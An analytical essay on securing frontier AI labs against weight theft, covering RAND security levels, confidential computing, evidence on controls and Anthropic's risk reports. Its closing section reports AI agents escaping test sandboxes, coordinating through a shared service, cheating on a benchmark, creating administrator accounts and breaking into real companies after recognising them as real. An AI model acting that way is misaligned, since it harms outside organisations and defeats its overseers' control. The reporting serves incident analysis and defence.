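The limit works only if the answers leaving the enclave are much smaller than the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A token of text takes roughly 32 bits, so a connection of 1 megabit a second can carry about 2.7 billion tokens a day. That is plenty for a research team, and enough for 270,000 customers who each receive 10,000 tokens a day. A service with 100 million such customers would need about 370 megabits a second, and the weights could leave through that connection in 12 hours.

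A popular service could still make theft slower by monitoring its traffic. A thief who used all 370 megabits per second would cut off every customer and be noticed, while one who hid in 1 per cent of the traffic would need 50 days. But a model's size protects it much better if only employees use it than if the company sells it to the public.

A thief could shorten the wait by storing each number less precisely. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, would cut 185 days to about 46 but make the model somewhat worse. If the developer kept copies in ten enclaves and the thief had access to all of them, the thief could take a tenth of the file from each at the same time, which is one reason to keep few copies. A thief inside the building could also carry the model out on a pocket-sized disk, which can hold 2 terabytes. The speed limit is therefore of little use without guards and searches at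 the door.

It also applies only to data going out. Training requires huge amounts of incoming data, some of which may contain hidden instructions or examples meant to corrupt the model. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to quarantine all outside data until they have screened it, but concede that the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. An enclave might therefore prevent the theft of a model but not its sabotage.

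### Confidential computing and its limits

Even inside an enclave, someone has to administer the machines, and confidential computing can hide the weights from that person too. Encryption ordinarily protects a file only in storage or in transit, because a computer has to decrypt the file to use it. With confidential computing, a chip decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.

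The developer sends the model's weights to the server in encrypted form. The server's protected hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The developer's key system compares this signed statement, called an attestation, with the approved version and releases the decryption key only if the two match. After that, an administrator who looks at the server's main memory should see only encrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a company that runs models can use the technique to protect its customers' data as well as the model.

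Ordinary companies can buy this technology, which counts in favour of the standard view. VentureBeat reports a survey in which 18 per cent of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57 per cent were piloting it. The market researcher IDC carried out the survey with the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology, so the figures may overstate its use. They also don't show how many organisations use it for AI models.

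It is less clear whether commercial products can stop a state. Thiergart and colleagues find that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend partly on the ordinary processor next to the AI chip, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre, but an intelligence service might place a technician inside it. Nvidia's newer Rubin system extends encryption across a whole rack, which should make it harder to intercept data between chips but doesn't by itself stop a technician who can take a chip apart.

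Approved code can leak data too. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of numbers within the chip's memory and another sends a block of results to the user. Both are necessary, but an attacker who controls their order could copy weights into the results block and send them out, repeating this until they had the whole file. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip accept only approved sequences of operations. A developer could also merge many small operations into larger programs and verify that those programs can't leak data. The second method needs no help from the chip manufacturer, but it makes the developer's own software more complicated.

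The more ambitious proposal is to build the bank's tamper-resistant box for AI. RAND recommended in 2024 developing such a device with an interface designed for machine learning. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since ranked what the field should do, with help from more than 20 experts and officials. It places confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Some of its authors work for companies that sell security testing or tools for monitoring AI agents, and they disclose that several recommendations could help their businesses, though neither hardware proposal is among the examples they give.

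A national policy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, and better sharing of threat information ranked second, but a CISO can't buy either. The pump company's CISO can usually order a missing safeguard from another supplier, whereas some of the safeguards missing at SL5 are research projects or government policies.

### What isolation costs researchers

Even existing safeguards can be too disruptive to use. Thiergart said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also doubted that the companies could get their best engineers to move to a remote desert data centre.

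Suppose a researcher runs 20 short experiments a day, each based on the result of the one before. If every new program needs four hours of testing and approval before it can access the weights, she can run only two a day. She could prepare several in parallel, but that helps only when she doesn't need one result to design the next experiment. The company could remove some of the delay by automating the tests.

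The controls would burden some staff more than others. Engineers improving a website might barely notice them, but researchers who study a model's internal workings need direct access to the weights, and many safety researchers need to run unusual tests on the most capable model available. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the burden by letting less capable models and most experiments run outside the enclaves.

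The controls could hamper large training runs more. Each enclave has to stay in a single building, and any transfer too big for the slow connection has to travel on encrypted disks. This may rule out training one model across several sites, though Thiergart and colleagues speculate that developers might find a method in which the sites exchange data perhaps once a day. They would drop the disk requirement if someone could show that encrypted long-distance connections are secure against attacks by states.

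A company can prepare to adopt these controls later without accepting all their drawbacks now. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short essay for security chiefs, recommends starting with work that hardly affects researchers. The company could lay extra network cables without using them yet. With employees' consent, it could record which websites they need and find replacements, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. It could also test a more secure way of using model weights, learn what annoys people, and let them return to the old way while it builds a better version. If it waits until the threat is urgent, everyone will have to use the first version.

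Buildings and chips cost more to prepare, and whether to prepare them early depends on the estimated loss. Suppose that early preparation costs $100 million and brings full protection forward by two and a half years. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of theft, the earlier calculation gave an expected loss of $6.7 million a year for the developer alone. Preparing early would save at most $17 million, and a CISO who counted only the company's losses would reject it. If she also counted a 1-in-100 chance that a theft leads to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would rise to $107 million a year. Early preparation could then save up to $268 million, and she would approve it.

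As with the chlorine tank in the earlier example, the company can calculate its own costs and benefits correctly and still make the wrong decision. The same would be true of less expensive safeguards if they mainly protected outsiders.

### Whether anyone can reach SL5

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presented a design for an SL5 facility that "can be implemented today using proven technologies". The two positions are compatible because the new design is meant only for protecting a finished model while it answers questions, not for training one.

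The facility would have strictly separated parts. Some connections between them would pass through data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. For critical components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. Such proofs are practical only if the design is small, so RAND wants components with as few features as possible.

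The facility would run fixed software, have little connection to the outside world and admit few people. RAND recommends such a facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates its products every few weeks and sells them to millions of people could not run its main business this way. RAND also calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so its confidence is based on the individual technologies rather than on experience with a complete facility.

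The SL5 draft is meant for a company that is still training models, especially one close to automating its AI research. Its 2028 or 2029 target is less certain. Besides the doubts about vetting and screening, Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. In 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving firmly into SL3. She also listed an open question, whether a company at SL5 could keep running models for users at all. RAND's design suggests it could for a few specialised users, but not yet for the public.

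Some practitioners think even this is too hopeful. One, with experience in formal security work, argues that nobody can expect to protect a file in use against a top-priority state operation for two years. The machines need maintenance, parts from suppliers and software changes, and each of these gives a patient attacker another opportunity. The practitioner also thinks RAND's list leaves out several standard espionage techniques.

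SL5 is a demanding goal. As a rough illustration, suppose it means an 80 per cent chance of keeping the weights safe for two years, and that a state makes ten independent attempts in that time. Each attempt can then have at most about a 2.2 per cent chance of success. Most of the scores RAND's experts gave top-priority state operations are far higher, although the experts assumed a victim with only basic security.

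Layered defence makes the target look less impossible. If an attempt has to get through three independent layers, each can fail 28 per cent of the time and the developer still reaches the 2.2 per cent figure. Much of the dispute is about whether the layers are independent. A speed limit and a locked door might be, since a hacker who defeats one still faces the other. But a custodian who works for a foreign state may already be past the vetting, the door and some of the software controls, and a backdoor in a chip could defeat both encryption and isolation. Requiring two custodians to be present is partly an attempt to restore a layer that one traitor would remove.

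The practitioner also predicts that companies will refuse the measures that matter most, especially isolation and strict rules for suppliers, and adopt weaker ones that they call equivalent. The SL5 draft gives this some support, since it replaces government clearances with private vetting and has the company's own security chief certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues don't claim that these substitutes are equivalent, and they ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A developer under commercial pressure might treat the substitutes as equivalent anyway.

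The ordinary method of choosing controls works for SL3, where the job differs from the pump company's only in degree. A competent, well-funded CISO can find suitable safeguards in the catalogue and put them in place. For SL5, the same method may leave her without an adequate set of controls, at least if the company wants to keep training models and selling them to the public. That meets the test for a difference in kind, although the difference could disappear if the chips arrive and governments agree to help with vetting. A company willing to run a finished model under RAND's restrictions may already be able to find adequate controls.

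Getting only partway from SL3 to SL5 would still be much better than staying at SL3. Defences that stop most ordinary state operations reduce the number of governments that could steal a model and force the rest to spend more on each attempt. They also keep out criminal groups, which might sell a stolen copy to anyone, whereas a government would have its own reasons to guard one.

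## Checking whether the defences work

The pump company's CISO bought offline backups and quicker updates because she expected them to cut the yearly chance of a ransomware attack from 5 per cent to 2. Her testers and auditor can check whether the backups run and the updates arrive, but one company has too few attacks for them to measure whether the chance fell to 2 per cent. She needs studies of many companies to find that out. Those studies are less useful to a frontier developer's CISO, because few of the attackers in them resemble the ones she worries about most.

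### What researchers have measured

Multifactor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, has some of the best results. Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service that had shown suspicious activity. The Microsoft team reviewed accounts by hand to see which ones attackers had entered, then extrapolated to all users. They estimated that MFA cuts the risk of a break-in by 99.2 per cent, or by 98.6 per cent if the password has already leaked.

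Insurance data show a much smaller effect for the same control. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the broker Marsh McLennan (2023), compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that used MFA for all remote and administrator logins were about 29 per cent less likely to have an incident. Companies that automatically hardened their systems, for example by switching off services they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have one as companies that didn't.

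The two MFA results are compatible because one is about accounts and the other is about companies. Suppose a company has 2,000 accounts, each with a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year without MFA. If MFA works as well as Microsoft estimates and covers every account, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is about 14 per cent. If the company forgets to cover 100 old accounts, the chance is 68 per cent. Attackers can also avoid the login by exploiting a flaw in the software.

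Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed the published evidence in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* and similarly found that how well a company carries out a control matters more than whether it has one. The most effective measure was reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet, followed by installing updates quickly. Woods and Seymour both worked with the cyber insurer Coalition, which scans its customers for exposed systems, so they had unusually good data but also a commercial interest in the finding about exposure.

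Staff training did badly in the best experiment so far. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of the University of California San Diego's health system. They randomly assigned each employee either to no training or to one of several kinds, which appeared when the employee fell for an email. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 per cent lower than the untrained group's. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

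The wording of the email mattered much more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Even the weaker email would be enough for a patient attacker, because if 100 employees each have a 1.8 per cent chance of clicking, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one will. A CISO should therefore assume that someone will click, and choose controls that still work afterwards.

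### Careful companies and careless attackers

The phishing trial was randomised, but the MFA and insurance studies were not. Companies that adopt one control tend to be careful in other ways, so they would probably have fewer breaches anyway.

A useless control can look effective for this reason. For example, 1,000 careful companies might each have a 2 per cent yearly chance of a breach, and 1,000 careless ones a 10 per cent chance. If 80 per cent of the careful companies and 20 per cent of the careless ones buy the control, the 1,000 buyers would average 36 breaches a year and the 1,000 others would average 84. An analyst who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the control prevents 57 per cent of breaches.

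Analysts can reduce the problem by comparing companies of similar size and industry, but they can't easily measure how careful a company is. Coalition reported that customers with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. Attackers may have got in through the firewall, or it may have been a sign of an old, neglected network. A CISO should probably remove it in either case, though she shouldn't expect to cut her risk to a fifth.

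For a frontier developer, which attackers the data cover matters more than which companies they cover. Most attacks in these data are opportunistic, meaning that the attacker tries many targets and moves on from the difficult ones. Suppose criminals make 995 of every 1,000 attempts and states make the other five. A control that stops 99 per cent of the criminal attempts and none of the state ones would still stop 98.5 per cent of all attempts, so a developer worried mainly about states could not rely on the overall figure.

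Google's *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019) includes a table of the share of attacks that each login check blocked, broken down by type of attack.

| Login check | Automated attacks | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

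In Google's study, text-message codes stopped every automated attack but let through about a quarter of the targeted ones. Hardware keys did better because a key responds only to the real website, so a user can't give the login away on a fake page. The targeted attackers were far less capable than a state's best hackers. Some were groups that charged about $750 to break into an account. An intelligence service could bypass the key by attacking the laptop after its owner had logged in.

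### What is known about defence against states

The closest substitute for a randomised trial of defences against intelligence services is a red-team exercise, in which friendly specialists imitate a capable attacker. No one has run such a trial, and it is hard to imagine how they could.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has published reports on several of its red-team exercises. In 2022 it tested a large critical-infrastructure organisation that had asked for the exercise and that CISA considered mature in its security. The team got in by phishing employees, moved between sites and reached systems close to the most sensitive ones. The defenders never noticed, even when the team tried to provoke a response. But a multifactor authentication prompt kept the team out of one sensitive system, and the team ran out of time before it could enter a second. In a later exercise at a federal agency,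 CISA's team imitated a state attacker and stayed undetected for about five months.

These results fit RAND's view that ordinary good security can't reliably keep states out. They also show that some controls still slow a team already inside the network. But CISA's advisories describe only a few organisations, chosen because others could learn from them, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

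Detection times show a similar pattern. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, reported a median of 11 days between break-in and discovery for cases in 2024, down from 416 days in 2011. Ransomware accounts for part of that improvement, because the attackers announce themselves. Google's researchers found that the intruders in BRICKSTORM, an espionage campaign they linked to China, had been inside for an average of 393 days. Comparing a median with an average can't explain most of that 36-fold difference. Even at 1 megabit a second, 393 days is long enough to copy the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier example twice.

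Official reviews can explain why a particular defence failed. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, concluded that the 2023 theft of American officials' email with a stolen Microsoft signing key was preventable. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it long before the intrusion. The board also found that other cloud companies used safeguards Microsoft lacked. The State Department detected the intrusion because it paid for extra logs and had written its own alert.

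By the test for a difference in kind, this is evidence of poor execution, because a better-run Microsoft could have prevented the theft with methods its competitors already used. The attackers might still have found another way in. Microsoft never established how they got the key.

Successful defences are harder to find. If a state gives up on a well-defended company, the company may not know that it was a target, and if it does know, it has little reason to tell the state which control worked. Suppose states make 100 attempts, defenders stop 90, and investigators later discover and publish half of the ten thefts that succeed. The public would hear of five thefts and none of the 90 successful defences. But undiscovered thefts make defenders look better than they are, so the public record could either overstate or understate their success.

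The security company Cloudflare has published two partial exceptions. In 2022, criminals got three of its employees to type their passwords into a fake login page, but couldn't use the passwords because Cloudflare also required hardware keys. The same campaign succeeded at Twilio, a communications company. In November 2023, an intruder that Cloudflare believed to be working for a state got in with credentials that had been stolen from a supplier and that Cloudflare had forgotten to replace. In the roughly nine days before Cloudflare's staff noticed, the intruder read internal documents and some source code, but divisions within the network kept it away from customer systems. A similar intrusion at an AI developer would be very bad if the weights were among the files the intruder could read, rather than behind one of those divisions.

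### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

The press report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 came from the Financial Times, which cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters, according to Daily Sabah. The public doesn't know who carried out the assessments, which systems they covered or what evidence the assessors saw.

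Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' defences, told the newspaper on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as reported by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She said better protection would require isolating systems, stricter control of suppliers and less access for employees, which could slow the companies' work. Anne Neuberger, who formerly led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thought the companies could do much more and should be required to. Anthropic answered that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem needed cooperation between companies and governments.

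The rating is believable, partly because nobody quoted in these accounts disputes it and partly because it fits Thiergart's 2025 estimate for frontier developers in general. But it is weak evidence about whether the defences work, which is what matters to an auditor. A company "just below" SL3 might lack two minor controls out of RAND's 262, or it might have all of them on paper while an old server with access to the weights remains outside the security programme.

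### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic describes its own defences in more detail, using a scale called AI Safety Levels (ASL), which is separate from RAND's despite the similar name. Its *Risk Report* for February 2026 described a programme to protect models at ASL-3 against most attackers who don't work for states, including criminals, activists and corporate spies. The programme did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with "capabilities like novel zero-day attack chains", which combine several software flaws that the makers don't yet know about. Anthropic wrote that stopping either group would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

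The company repeated the concession in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. Anthropic gave three reasons to expect the problem to get harder:

- New computing capacity comes from several providers, some of which have weaker security than others.
- AI models improve faster than defences, so attackers become more capable.
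- Blocking distillation and checking customers more strictly makes theft of the weights more attractive by comparison.

Unusually, the third reason means that a successful control in one part of the company can increase the danger in another. It supports the earlier argument that stopping distillation would make American weights more worth stealing.

These concessions are stronger evidence than Anthropic's claims about which attackers it can stop. A company has little to gain from telling customers and investors that foreign states might be able to steal its main asset, though the warning could soften criticism after a theft. Nobody outside the company has publicly verified the more favourable claims.

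Anthropic's definitions also help explain Rosen's remark. RAND's third grade of attacker includes an employee with sensitive access, so a company at SL3 should be able to stop one. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. RAND's employees with sensitive access and Anthropic's sophisticated insiders are largely the same people. Anthropic may have controls that would stop many of them, such as requiring a second employee to approve access, but it doesn't claim to be well protected against them. So by its own account, Anthropic has not shown that it fully meets SL3.

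In both reports Anthropic lists the same ten notable controls, among them limits on outgoing data, hardware keys and hourly re-authentication for administrators. In August it added caveats to six of the ten, then removed the caveats from the public version without indicating which six had them, as ai.rud.is points out. The February list has only one marked redaction. The defences may have developed more weaknesses in six months, or the company may have examined them more closely. Publishing the caveats could help an attacker, so the redaction is reasonable, but it leaves the public unable to judge more than half the list.

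In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that its theft would be extremely bad and objected that the company still puts state attackers out of scope. The objection is fair as a judgement of the result, since the model to be protected is more dangerous and the stated level of protection hasn't changed. But it doesn't show that Anthropic neglected a defence it could have had by now, because the SL5 measures take a long time to prepare.

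### Two readings of "highly protected"

In May 2025 Anthropic began applying its ASL-3 standard to its most capable new model. Under the standard, the company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It reported more than 100 security controls, many of them established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

A reader could take "most attackers" as a count or as a statement about risk. Suppose 1,000 groups might try to steal the weights, and the defences stop 990 of them almost every time. The other ten are states, each with a 10 per cent chance of success in a given year. The company is highly protected against 99 per cent of attackers, but there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one state gets the weights within the year. Anthropic did list the attackers it excluded, but someone who saw only the phrase might be misled.

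The public dispute was about which people the exclusions covered. Just over a week before activating the standard, Anthropic changed a footnote. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). The company called this a minor revision.

The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company broke even the revised rule. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon and Google, which also develop AI. Anthropic had helped write a paper on the measures that would make it much harder for a data centre's operator to extract weights, and most of those measures were not yet standard practice. From this, the essay infers that people at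 Amazon or Google could steal the weights.

Whether that follows depends on what "access" means in the definition of a sophisticated insider. If it means being able to reach a machine that processes the weights, a Google technician who services the server is a sophisticated insider, and the standard doesn't cover him. Anthropic would then be keeping its promise, but the promise would exclude many people at other companies. If it means permission to use the weights, the standard does cover the technician, and Anthropic has to be highly protected against him.

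Anthropic's defenders in the discussion took the second reading and said the company met it. They thought very few people at the partner companies had permission to use the weights. The critic doubted that the defences against everyone else were good enough. Neither side offered a test in which someone with a technician's access tried to take the weights. The critic's main evidence was that a set of recommended measures wasn't common yet. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's partners had installed. Anthropic's defenders relied on the company's assurances about its own compliance.

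Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found many of AI developers' safety commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, even though critics were disputing its wording. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover only published policies, so a company with good unpublished practices could be safer than its score suggests.

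### What evidence to ask for

An auditor, director or regulator judging a developer's defences can ask for several kinds of evidence, each of which misses different problems.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or certificate, such as SOC 2 | The controls in the agreed scope exist and ran for the period audited | Systems outside the scope; how the controls fare against a capable attacker |
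| Coverage figures | How many accounts, machines and suppliers each control protects | Attacks that avoid the control |
| Red-team exercise | A route to the weights that works, or one team's failure to find one | Other routes and stronger attackers |
| Detection test | How long staff take to notice a staged theft | Thefts quieter than the test |
| Record of incidents | Which controls failed, and for how long | Incidents nobody detected |

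Anthropic has tried to align its programme with SOC 2 and similar standards. An audit against them is useful, but whoever is judging the defences should first check what it covered. A clean audit of the customer website would not show whether the machines that hold the weights are secure.

Coverage figures take little work to collect and are often more informative, as one of Anthropic's failures shows. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against requests for help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback vendors. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the company from logging what they would have caught, so the logs did not reveal the gap. An auditor who asked whether Anthropic had such filters would have been told, correctly, that it did, but sending a forbidden test request through each route into the model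 would have exposed the gap in a day. A judge can apply the same idea to the weights by asking for a list of every system that can read them, then checking whether the controls work on each one.

A red team finds weaknesses that the defenders haven't thought of. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed. A successful attack is strong evidence that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that there is none. After one failed attempt, the true chance of success could still be as high as 95 per cent by the usual statistical standard. Ten independent failures would rule out a chance above about 26 per cent. To rule out anything above the 2.2 per cent in the earlier SL5 illustration, a company would need about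 135 failures in a row, by teams as good as the attacker.

No developer can hire testers who match the highest grade of attacker. RAND's OC5 attacker has 1,000 specialists and a billion dollars, and commercial testers can't lawfully threaten an employee's family or tamper with a supplier's chips. A developer can partly compensate by giving the testers an engineer's login or control of one server, so that they can test whether the next layer holds without spending months on the first. The testers can also stage the theft of a dummy file to measure how quickly the defenders notice. For criminals and ordinary insiders, a competent CISO can use these methods to judge reasonably well whether the defences work, so the task differs from the pump company's only in degree.

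Tests can reveal weaknesses that a top-priority state operation (OC5) could exploit, but they can't establish that the weights are safe from one. This is a difference in kind from ordinary corporate security, though defence contractors have long had the same problem. As with those contractors, a government can help by lending specialists who know how foreign intelligence services work. CISA already tests organisations that ask for it. But even those specialists couldn't rehearse a full OC5 attack, so they could only give an informed opinion about one.

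An outside reviewer also needs access to material the public can't see. Anthropic's policy now allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, to request an external review of a risk report. According to Zvi, the trust did not request one for August. A reviewer with the full text could read the six missing caveats and ask the security staff about each one.

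The judge can also ask the company to replace phrases such as "highly protected" with testable claims. For example, the company might claim that a data-centre technician with physical access to a server, but no permission to use the weights, has less than a 5 per cent chance of copying them within a year. The company would have to explain how it arrived at 5 per cent, and outside testers, given the technician's access, could try to prove the claim wrong.

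## Managing AI agents that have access to the network

The pump company's CISO has one important AI agent, which reorders spare parts. It needs to read the stock list and place orders with three suppliers. She gives it its own account, caps each order at $500 and logs what it does. If it goes wrong, the company ends up with more spare parts than it needs.

A frontier developer's agents do much more. Anthropic's models write over 80 per cent of its code, and OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Models also help build and monitor their successors. For this work they need credentials and permission to run programs, sometimes close to the company's most valuable files.

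The asset the CISO is protecting can therefore take unauthorised actions itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists, alongside the theft of weights, the danger that the company's own models might break out of its systems or that someone might turn a model against those systems. Anthropic's security team concluded in April 2026 that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because it was using agents on a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring weren't built for.

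### The agent as an account and as an employee

Companies have long given powerful accounts to software. A backup program may have access to every file a company has. The usual safeguards are a separate credential for each program, the fewest permissions it can work with (least privilege), a network divided into sections, and logs. Alarms for unusual behaviour work well for a backup program because it does the same thing every night. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so its log looks different every day and unusual behaviour is harder to define.

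A CISO can manage an AI agent in some of the ways she manages a new engineer. She can give it limited access at first, require someone else to approve risky actions, and watch for odd behaviour. But she can't count on the fear of dismissal or prosecution, which helps keep employees honest. She also has to replace background checks with tests of how the model behaves, and those tests may not predict what it does later.

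### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it never intended to release, could exploit software flaws. It switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without direct internet access. The agents got out through a shared internal service that supplied software packages, then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

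Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its agents.

Any CISO would recognize many of the failures. Many test environments shared one credential for the package service. In a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, agents took over a machine through a publicly known but unpatched flaw. OpenAI also had several earlier chances to stop them.

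| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with others, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which they traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Signs that someone had administrator control of the package service | Staff took it offline, blocked the known route and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
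| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from security practitioners at the research and advisory firm IANS, emphasizes incident response. Most of the evidence about May and June comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. But OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings it had failed to heed.

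The agents' cooperation was new. OpenAI had meant them to work alone on separate tasks, but they left notes for one another in the package service, using it as a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how some looked for credentials, some looked for software flaws, and others coordinated the work. They found previously unknown flaws in both the package service and Hugging Face's systems. During the cleanup, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

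The agents also rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the correct answer from cheating. They carried on because they had read that the test also checked how they found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

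The agents weren't all equally willing to break into real systems. Some left the message board after recognising that others were doing so. One agent hesitated to run code at Hugging Face because its instructions didn't cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant one treated this as authorisation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

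That "GO" is a warning for any company that wants agents to approve one another's work. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one dangerous request in 100. Two reviewers who judge independently would both approve only one in 10,000. But if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, they would both approve close to one in 100. Least privilege also weakens when agents share their access. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest to use, so limiting each agent's access separately did not limit what the group could reach.

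### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, as reported in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed.

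An outside partner, Irregular, had built all the tests. In each one, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. In the three incidents from the July review, Claude got into organisations' systems through weak passwords and other basic security flaws. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had made contact with by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

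This was an ordinary mistake, and a check of the internet connection before each test would have caught it. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It found no sign that any of its agents had cooperated or pursued goals beyond the assigned task.

A configuration error is a weaker explanation for how the models responded to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

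In July, Anthropic said these incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which developers fail to make a model behave as they intend. It based this partly on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as a simulation. It has since changed its mind. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model, whose behaviour had looked the most reassuring, also usually continued its attack when re-run. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless about harm.

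Anthropic's revision is more credible because the company had an interest in blaming the configuration. METR is investigating the incidents independently. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

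Incidents were rare even in these tests, at about one run in 23,500. An employee who did one such task every working day would take about a century to do 23,500, but a developer's agents can do that many in weeks or less. The rate for everyday work is probably much lower, since the models in these tests were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. Still, a CISO who judges agents as she would a single employee will underestimate how often incidents happen.

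### The pauses

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It later paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for completing tasks) for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

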